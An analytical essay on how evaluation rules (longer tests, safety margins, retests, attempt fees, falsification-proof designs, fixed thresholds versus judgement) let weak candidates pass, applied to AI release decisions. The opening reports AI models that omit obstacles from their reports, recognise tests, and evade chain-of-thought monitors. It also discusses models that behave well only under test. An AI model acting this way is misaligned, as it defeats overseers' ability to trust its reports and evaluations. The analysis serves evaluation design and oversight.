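- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

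OpenAI says it is investigating why the models omit obstacles, according to Infobae. Truthful reporting was one of the two grounds for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra in the same broad area. The lapse may have been smaller or less serious than GPT-6.1's, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far GPT-6.2 had improved on GPT-6.1.

On one reading of these events, the filter worked. OpenAI found the faults before customers did, cancelled a planned launch and released a model that scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A conditional model that recognised the tests would have passed them, so GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not hide its faults. Noise could have caused the failure, but that is less likely because the model got worse in two separate kinds of behaviour.

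Later models may instead have become better at passing the test. A developer can cause this without training on the test. It may write new training tasks that resemble the ones the model failed, or train several versions and keep the one with the best score. Either step can produce a real improvement, an adaptation to the test, or both.

Suppose a developer retrains 100 models that failed a test. Fifty improve and then pass any relevant test 90% of the time. Twenty learn only to handle the old test, passing it 95% of the time but a new one only 30% of the time. The other thirty don't change and pass either test 30% of the time.

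| | Retrained | Pass the old test | Pass the old test twice | Pass the old test and a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really improved | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Adapted to the old test | 20 | 19 | 18.1 | 5.7 |
| Unchanged | 30 | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Share of passers that really improved | – | 62% | 66% | 83% |

A pass on the old test is good evidence that the retraining changed the model, but almost no evidence about whether the model improved or adapted, because both kinds of model nearly always pass. Repeating the old test mostly removes unchanged models, while a new test also removes most of the adapted ones. The example assumes that the developer keeps the new test out of training and that the models don't recognise it as a test.

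The rise in evaluation awareness makes GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. A measured failure rate of 3% then implies a rate of 6% in ordinary work if it recognises half of its tests, and 10% if it recognises 70%. The score could therefore stay the same while behaviour gets worse. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that tests should become more misleading and the challenges harder over time, so a merely similar score means that OpenAI is losing ground. This goes further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, though OpenAI can't rule that out with more of the same tests.

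## Rules that change who passes

An examiner who suspects that weak candidates are passing can change the test, the pass mark, the number of attempts or the value of a pass. Each change prevents some kinds of undeserved pass but not others, and most also cause some good candidates to fail.

### More questions or more runs

Noise falls with the square root of the number of questions. The table shows how longer tests would affect results in the example population, with the pass mark still at 60.

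| Questions | Noise | Share who pass | Passers' average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 19% | 53.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 8% | 56.6 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4% | 59.8 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 3% | 61.3 |

The first 75 extra questions raise the passers' average quality by 3.4 points, while the last 1,200 raise it by only 1.5. Without noise, the average would be 61.9.

Rerunning the same questions is easier than writing new ones but reduces noise less. Suppose that the choice of questions causes 60% of the variance on the 100-question test and that variation in a model's answers to the same question causes the rest. Ten runs then reduce the noise from 5 points to 4, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.9. Asking 1,000 different questions once each, which requires the same number of answers as the ten runs, would reduce it to 1.6.

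Reruns are more useful for comparing two AI agents on identical tasks. At the typical noise Bjarnason and colleagues measured, an examiner needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, the 164-question programming test, two models must differ by 11 points for an examiner to tell them apart if each answers different questions once. If they answer the same questions many times, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. A developer could therefore require a new model to do at least as well as its predecessor on the same questions, which needs far less testing than a fixed mark. But the standard would then change with each release, and a series of declines too small to detect could add up to a large one.

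A longer test reduces lucky passes and most gains from gambling, because luck averages out over more questions. It doesn't correct a biased score or stop a candidate who has memorised the questions. As Bertola's model shows, a longer test also lets a candidate who is safely above the mark ease off.

### A safety margin around the mark

Inspectors of physical goods face the same problem when an instrument reading falls close to a legal limit. JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement, sets out the options in its guide to conformity assessment. The simplest rule is to accept any item whose reading is within the limit, but a verdict on a reading exactly at the limit then has a 50% chance of being wrong. The alternative is a guard band, a gap between the real limit and the reading at which the verdict changes. With a gap of two standard deviations of the noise, an item exactly at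 the real limit has only a 2.3% chance of passing.

The gap can go on either side of the limit, depending on which mistake is worse. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, police using a radar with a 2% error should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. JCGM also describes a rule that limits the noise itself, under which an inspector may accept a measuring instrument only if the noise is at most a sixth of the permitted error.

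For a test of a dangerous capability, a safety margin requires the developer to show that the model's true success rate is below the mark. Suppose the mark is 20% and the test has 100 trials. A model with a true rate of 20% has a 4.7% chance of succeeding 13 times or fewer, and an 8% chance of 14 or fewer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 20%, the developer therefore needs a result of at most 13 successes.

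| True success rate | Passes with fewer than 20 successes | Passes with at most 13 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 88% |
| 15% | 89% | 35% |
| 20% | 46% | 5% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.3% |

The margin almost eliminates lucky passes by models whose true rate is above the mark, but a model with a true rate of 15%, which should pass, now fails 65% of the time. A larger test makes the rule fairer. With 400 trials, the limit is 66 successes, and the same model fails only 18% of the time.

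When a test finds no failures, the margin is simple to calculate. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability 3/n has only about a 5% chance of never occurring in n independent cases. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

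If OpenAI's test with a planted decoy had 400 runs, a result of no attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75% under the same conditions. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a good model can miss such a requirement. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs, and so of missing a 1% limit when its true rate is a tenth of that.

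A safety margin can also remove most of the benefit of gambling if the examiner scales it to each candidate's noise. With a margin of two standard deviations, the chance of passing is Φ(z − 2), which is below 2.3% for any candidate whose true quality is below the mark, however widely its scores vary. A fixed margin doesn't limit the chance in this way. If the mark rises from 60 to 70 for everyone, a candidate of quality 50 whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 still passes 16% of the time.

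A margin of two standard deviations limits each weak candidate's chance of passing to 2.3% per attempt, but it doesn't limit the share of passers who are weak. In the example population, this margin raises the mark from 60 to 80. A candidate who scores exactly 80 is still 81% likely to have a quality below 60, because candidates of higher quality are so rare. Retries also make the margin less effective. Someone with a 2.3% chance on each attempt has a 37% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

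### An independent retest

An examiner with two scores can require both to reach the mark or can average them. The table compares these rules at a mark of 60, with independent noise of 10 on each test.

| True quality | Passes one test | Passes both | Average of two reaches the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 3% | 8% |
| 55 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| 60 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 65 | 69% | 48% | 76% |
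| 70 | 84% | 71% | 92% |

Requiring two passes stops more weak candidates, but mainly because it is a stricter rule. In the example population, 5% of candidates pass both tests, and their average quality is 55.6. If the examiner instead averages the two scores and raises the pass mark to 64.3, 5% still pass, and their average quality is 56.0. Averaging does slightly better because it uses how far each score was from the mark.

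Requiring a candidate to pass both of two tests is safer than averaging the scores when a test occasionally goes badly wrong. Suppose a candidate of quality 50 normally has noise of 2, but a fault adds 30 points to one of its scores. Its average rises to about 65, which is enough to pass, but it still fails the other test. If such a fault occurs in one test in 200, this candidate passes on average score about 1% of the time but passes both tests only about once in 40,000 attempts.

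Whether a drug must succeed in both trials or in either one matters even more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects two successful trials of a new drug, or one with especially strong results. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) calculate that a placebo would pass 0.0625% of the time if both trials must succeed at the usual significance level, and 4.94% of the time if either is enough. The second rule is looser than normal practice, but they note that the FDA approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

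Repeating a test is more informative for individual tasks than for a whole benchmark. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted the same 32 programming scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only some of the time. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. Anyone relying on the model for a particular task therefore needs repeated tests of that task.

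*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running every task five times, and describes a pass in only one of the five runs as "luck recorded as competence". It first discards runs that broke down, for example because the agent's software environment stopped working. That is reasonable, but most such faults lower a score, so this step doesn't remove runs in which a fault helped the candidate.

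A retest can't expose a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. As the release filter example showed, requiring more passes can raise the share of such models among those that pass, because sound models sometimes fail.

### Recording, limiting or charging for attempts

An examiner who knows how many attempts a candidate has made can raise the pass mark to compensate. With noise of 10, for example, the examiner must raise the mark from 60 to 68.3 to keep a candidate of quality 50 at a 16% chance of passing over five attempts. A candidate of quality 65 then has a 90% chance of passing over five attempts but only a 37% chance with one, so the rule forces everyone to keep trying. Allowing only one attempt avoids this but gives a good candidate who is unlucky no second chance. Both rules also require the examiner to see every attempt, and a developer can run a public benchmark in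 private as often as it likes.

Charging for each attempt can deter weak candidates from entering. In Bates and colleagues' model, a drug company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it stays out. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, so it enters. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an 80% pass rate for effective drugs, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

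The condition for keeping such companies out is

chance that a poor candidate passes × value of a pass ≤ cost of an attempt

A regulator can meet this condition by making the test stricter. If an ineffective drug passes only 0.5% of the time, the company with a billion-dollar market again loses $5 million on average. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many poor candidates there are must meet this condition to get the best guaranteed result.

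The condition can also justify an easier test. If approval is worth only five times the cost of a trial, poor candidates stay out even when they would pass 20% of the time. Suppose an effective drug scores, on average, one standard deviation of the noise above an ineffective one. Relaxing the test so that ineffective drugs pass 20% of the time instead of 5% then raises the effective drug's chance of approval from 26% to 56%.

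Bates and colleagues apply the calculation to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million. The table gives a company's average profit from knowingly testing a placebo.

| Rule | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter cutoff | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
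| Either of two trials | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

They add that a company trying to bluff would prefer small trials, which are cheaper and have more variable results. The gambler's strategy relies on variable results in the same way.

If each attempt has a fee high enough that a poor candidate loses money on average, retrying doesn't help. A single fee for unlimited attempts would fail, because a poor candidate could keep trying until it passed. Charging doesn't deter candidates who wrongly believe they are good, or those who can raise their chance of passing by manipulation. It may also keep out good candidates who can't afford the risk. Most tests cost an AI developer very little compared with what a release is worth. But if a dangerous model has a 31% chance of a lucky pass, the charge would have to equal 31% of what the developer gains by avoiding safeguards to cancel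 the average gain from trying.

A company can also get extra chances within a single trial by checking the results along the way and stopping when they look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) removes this advantage by using a different measure of evidence. The measure behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the drug works. If the drug doesn't work, the gambler has at most $1 on average, whenever the company stops. The chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the company checks.

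### Fresh questions, hidden marks and tests that expect lies

New questions make memorised answers useless, but they also make scores harder to compare, because one version may be easier than another. This problem is worse for accurate tests. If versions differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 3 points, noise of 2 points rises to 3.6, while noise of 10 rises only to 10.4. New questions also mean that a person's luck will differ between attempts, so they work best when the examiner averages the results.

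Hiding the pass mark stops graders from raising scores that fall just short, as teachers did in the New York Regents exams. An examiner could also draw a random pass mark for each candidate, but this has the same effect on passing as adding noise to the scores. If the pass mark has a standard deviation of 10, a candidate of quality 50 passes 24% of the time instead of 16%. A secret pass mark that is the same for everyone doesn't add this noise, but outsiders can't tell whether the examiner chose it after seeing the scores unless someone independent has held a copy from the start.

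Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how an examiner should test candidates who can fake their quality. One example is car makers whose vehicles recognised an emissions test and polluted less during it. In their model, a bigger lie takes more effort or risk. The best test sets the pass mark above the quality the examiner needs and passes some poor candidates at random so that they have no reason to lie.

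Suppose that true quality is spread evenly between 50 and 75, that 60 is good enough, and that each point of exaggeration cancels 5% of the benefit of passing. If the pass mark is 60, every candidate below 60 exaggerates enough to pass, because even a candidate of quality 50 keeps half the benefit. As a result, 40% of all candidates pass without being good enough.

If the examiner raises the mark to 75, no candidate below 55 can gain by exaggerating. A candidate of quality 58 still could, since exaggerating by 17 points would use up 85% of the value of a pass and leave a gain of 15%. The examiner therefore gives a candidate who honestly reports 58 a 15% chance of passing, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. Good candidates exaggerate up to 75, and all of them pass. Undeserved passes now go to only 2.5% of candidates, but the good ones give up an average of 37.5% of the value of a pass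 by exaggerating.

This method fails if faking has no downside. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the examiner can then learn something useful only by detecting the faking and discounting the result. If an AI model can behave well during a test with almost no downside, a higher mark won't help, and examiners need ways to detect whether it has recognised the test.

Testing more intensively can also encourage imitation. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who keeps a worker on probation until a test settles the matter. A bad worker can imitate a good one, but only by making a continual effort. For the test to tell them apart, imitation must not be worthwhile:

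rate of passes × gain from passing + rate of fails × loss from failing ≤ effort of imitation

Suppose the employer looks only for passes. If a pass would be worth 100 to a bad worker and imitation takes effort worth 5 a month, passes can come at a rate of at most 5% a month. A good worker then waits 20 months on average. Cetemen and Dilmé conclude that the employer must choose between accurate decisions after a long wait and immediate ones that may be wrong. An AI developer that widens access to a model in stages faces a similar choice if a badly behaved model can imitate a good one throughout each stage.

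### Consequences that rise with the score

A fixed pass mark of 60 gives the full reward to someone who scores 60 and nothing to someone who scores 59. Suppose instead that the reward rises steadily from zero at a score of 50 to its full value at 70. Raising a score from 57 to 60 then adds 15% of the full reward instead of all of it. With noise of 10, a candidate of quality 60 receives half the reward on average under either rule, but the standard deviation of that reward falls from 50% of the full reward to 36%.

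| True quality | Average reward, fixed mark of 60 | Average reward, rising from 50 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 20% |
| 55 | 31% | 33% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 65 | 69% | 67% |
| 70 | 84% | 80% |

A reward that rises gradually between 50 and 70 limits how much a lucky candidate gains, but does little to separate good candidates from bad ones. It removes the benefit of gambles whose results stay within that range, but a candidate at the bottom of the range can still gain by taking risks. Candidates have less to gain from manipulating their scores near the old pass mark and more to gain elsewhere, because someone who would have passed comfortably can now benefit from a few extra points.

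A regulator can combine gradual rewards with an entry fee. Under Chugg and colleagues' rules, it could charge $10 million, then grant sales rights worth $50 million when the evidence reaches 10 and another $500 million when the evidence reaches 100. An ineffective drug has at most a 10% chance of reaching the first level and a 1% chance of reaching the second. On average it earns no more than $5 million from each level, so its maker can't expect a profit.

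Rules that change who passes may also encourage candidates who are far from the mark. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models an online platform that promotes newcomers whose early work attracts enough viewers. Requiring more viewers often weakens the incentive to do good work, because passing becomes rarer without revealing more about the newcomer. Guaranteeing a number of early views strengthens that incentive, because some of the newcomer's effort then benefits them whether or not they pass.

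Some consequences are harder to divide into stages. A company can widen access to a model gradually, but it can't partly prevent the theft of a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement for AI

AI companies have been moving away from rules in which a single threshold determines what happens next. Anthropic's 2023 policy implied that the company would pause if a model reached a new level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. The February 2026 version dropped this commitment and introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place together. Anthropic kept some thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had adopted safety cases, which are arguments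 from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, argues for moving in the other direction. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and none scored above a C+. The index urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and to restore its commitment to pause. It asks OpenAI to set measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so the grades don't take OpenAI's safety cases into account.

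The main argument for a fixed line is that a company draws it before it knows the result. Outsiders can check whether a score crossed the line, and a company under pressure to release a model can't easily explain the score away. Cetemen and Dilmé's model of an employer testing a worker shows the value of such a commitment. An employer who can bind herself in advance keeps testing at the same intensity even when she is nearly certain about the worker, whereas without the commitment she would abandon that policy.

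But a threshold constrains a company only if the company can't move it or avoid admitting that a model has crossed it. Reviewers for the index call the weakened pause commitments a "moving goalpost". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic itself argued the old policy rewarded it for not declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They add that a footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. A threshold can also become uninformative, as it did for Anthropic's quick biology tests in its "zone of ambiguity".

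A decision based on judgement can draw on evidence that no single score captures, such as laboratory trials, expert opinion and behaviour in ordinary use, and can allow for a test that is obviously too easy. However, someone who wants a particular answer can choose which evidence to emphasise, much as a researcher can choose among analyses. A company that may keep rewriting a rejected safety case until reviewers accept it also gets repeated attempts to pass. Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's new policy more favourably, mainly because it reveals more about the company's reasoning. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances.

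Whether judgement is safer than a fixed line depends on how much it reduces noise and how far the judges lean towards release. With a fixed line at 60 and noise of 10, a model with a dangerous capability of 65 wrongly passes 31% of the time. If judges use a wider range of evidence that halves the noise, it passes only 16% of the time. But if they also lean towards release by 5 points, it passes 50% of the time. In this example, judgement is safer only if the judges lean towards release by less than 2.5 points.

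A company that ties its thresholds to risk, as the index requires, still has to use judgement. It can count how many laboratory questions a model answers correctly, but it can only estimate how much the model raises the chance of an attack, and others may dispute that estimate. A limit on the number of correct answers is easy to check, but that number may not reflect the risk.

Independent auditors could reduce the bias in that estimate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditors who have access to confidential information, choose their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The paper also calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such shopping is another form of repeated attempts, because a company that can consult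 five auditors and publish one opinion has five chances of a wrong approval. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can't yet provide the two highest of the paper's four levels of assurance, and that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

A company could also keep both methods but allow reviewers only to add safeguards, never to waive them. Crossing a fixed line would always trigger safeguards, and reviewers could also require them for models below it. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra before it had established that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. Under such a rule, a dangerous model would avoid safeguards only if it scored below the line and reviewers also judged it favourably. A larger number of harmless models would face restrictions too, and the company would have a strong incentive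 to set the line too high, so someone else would need to set or at least approve it.
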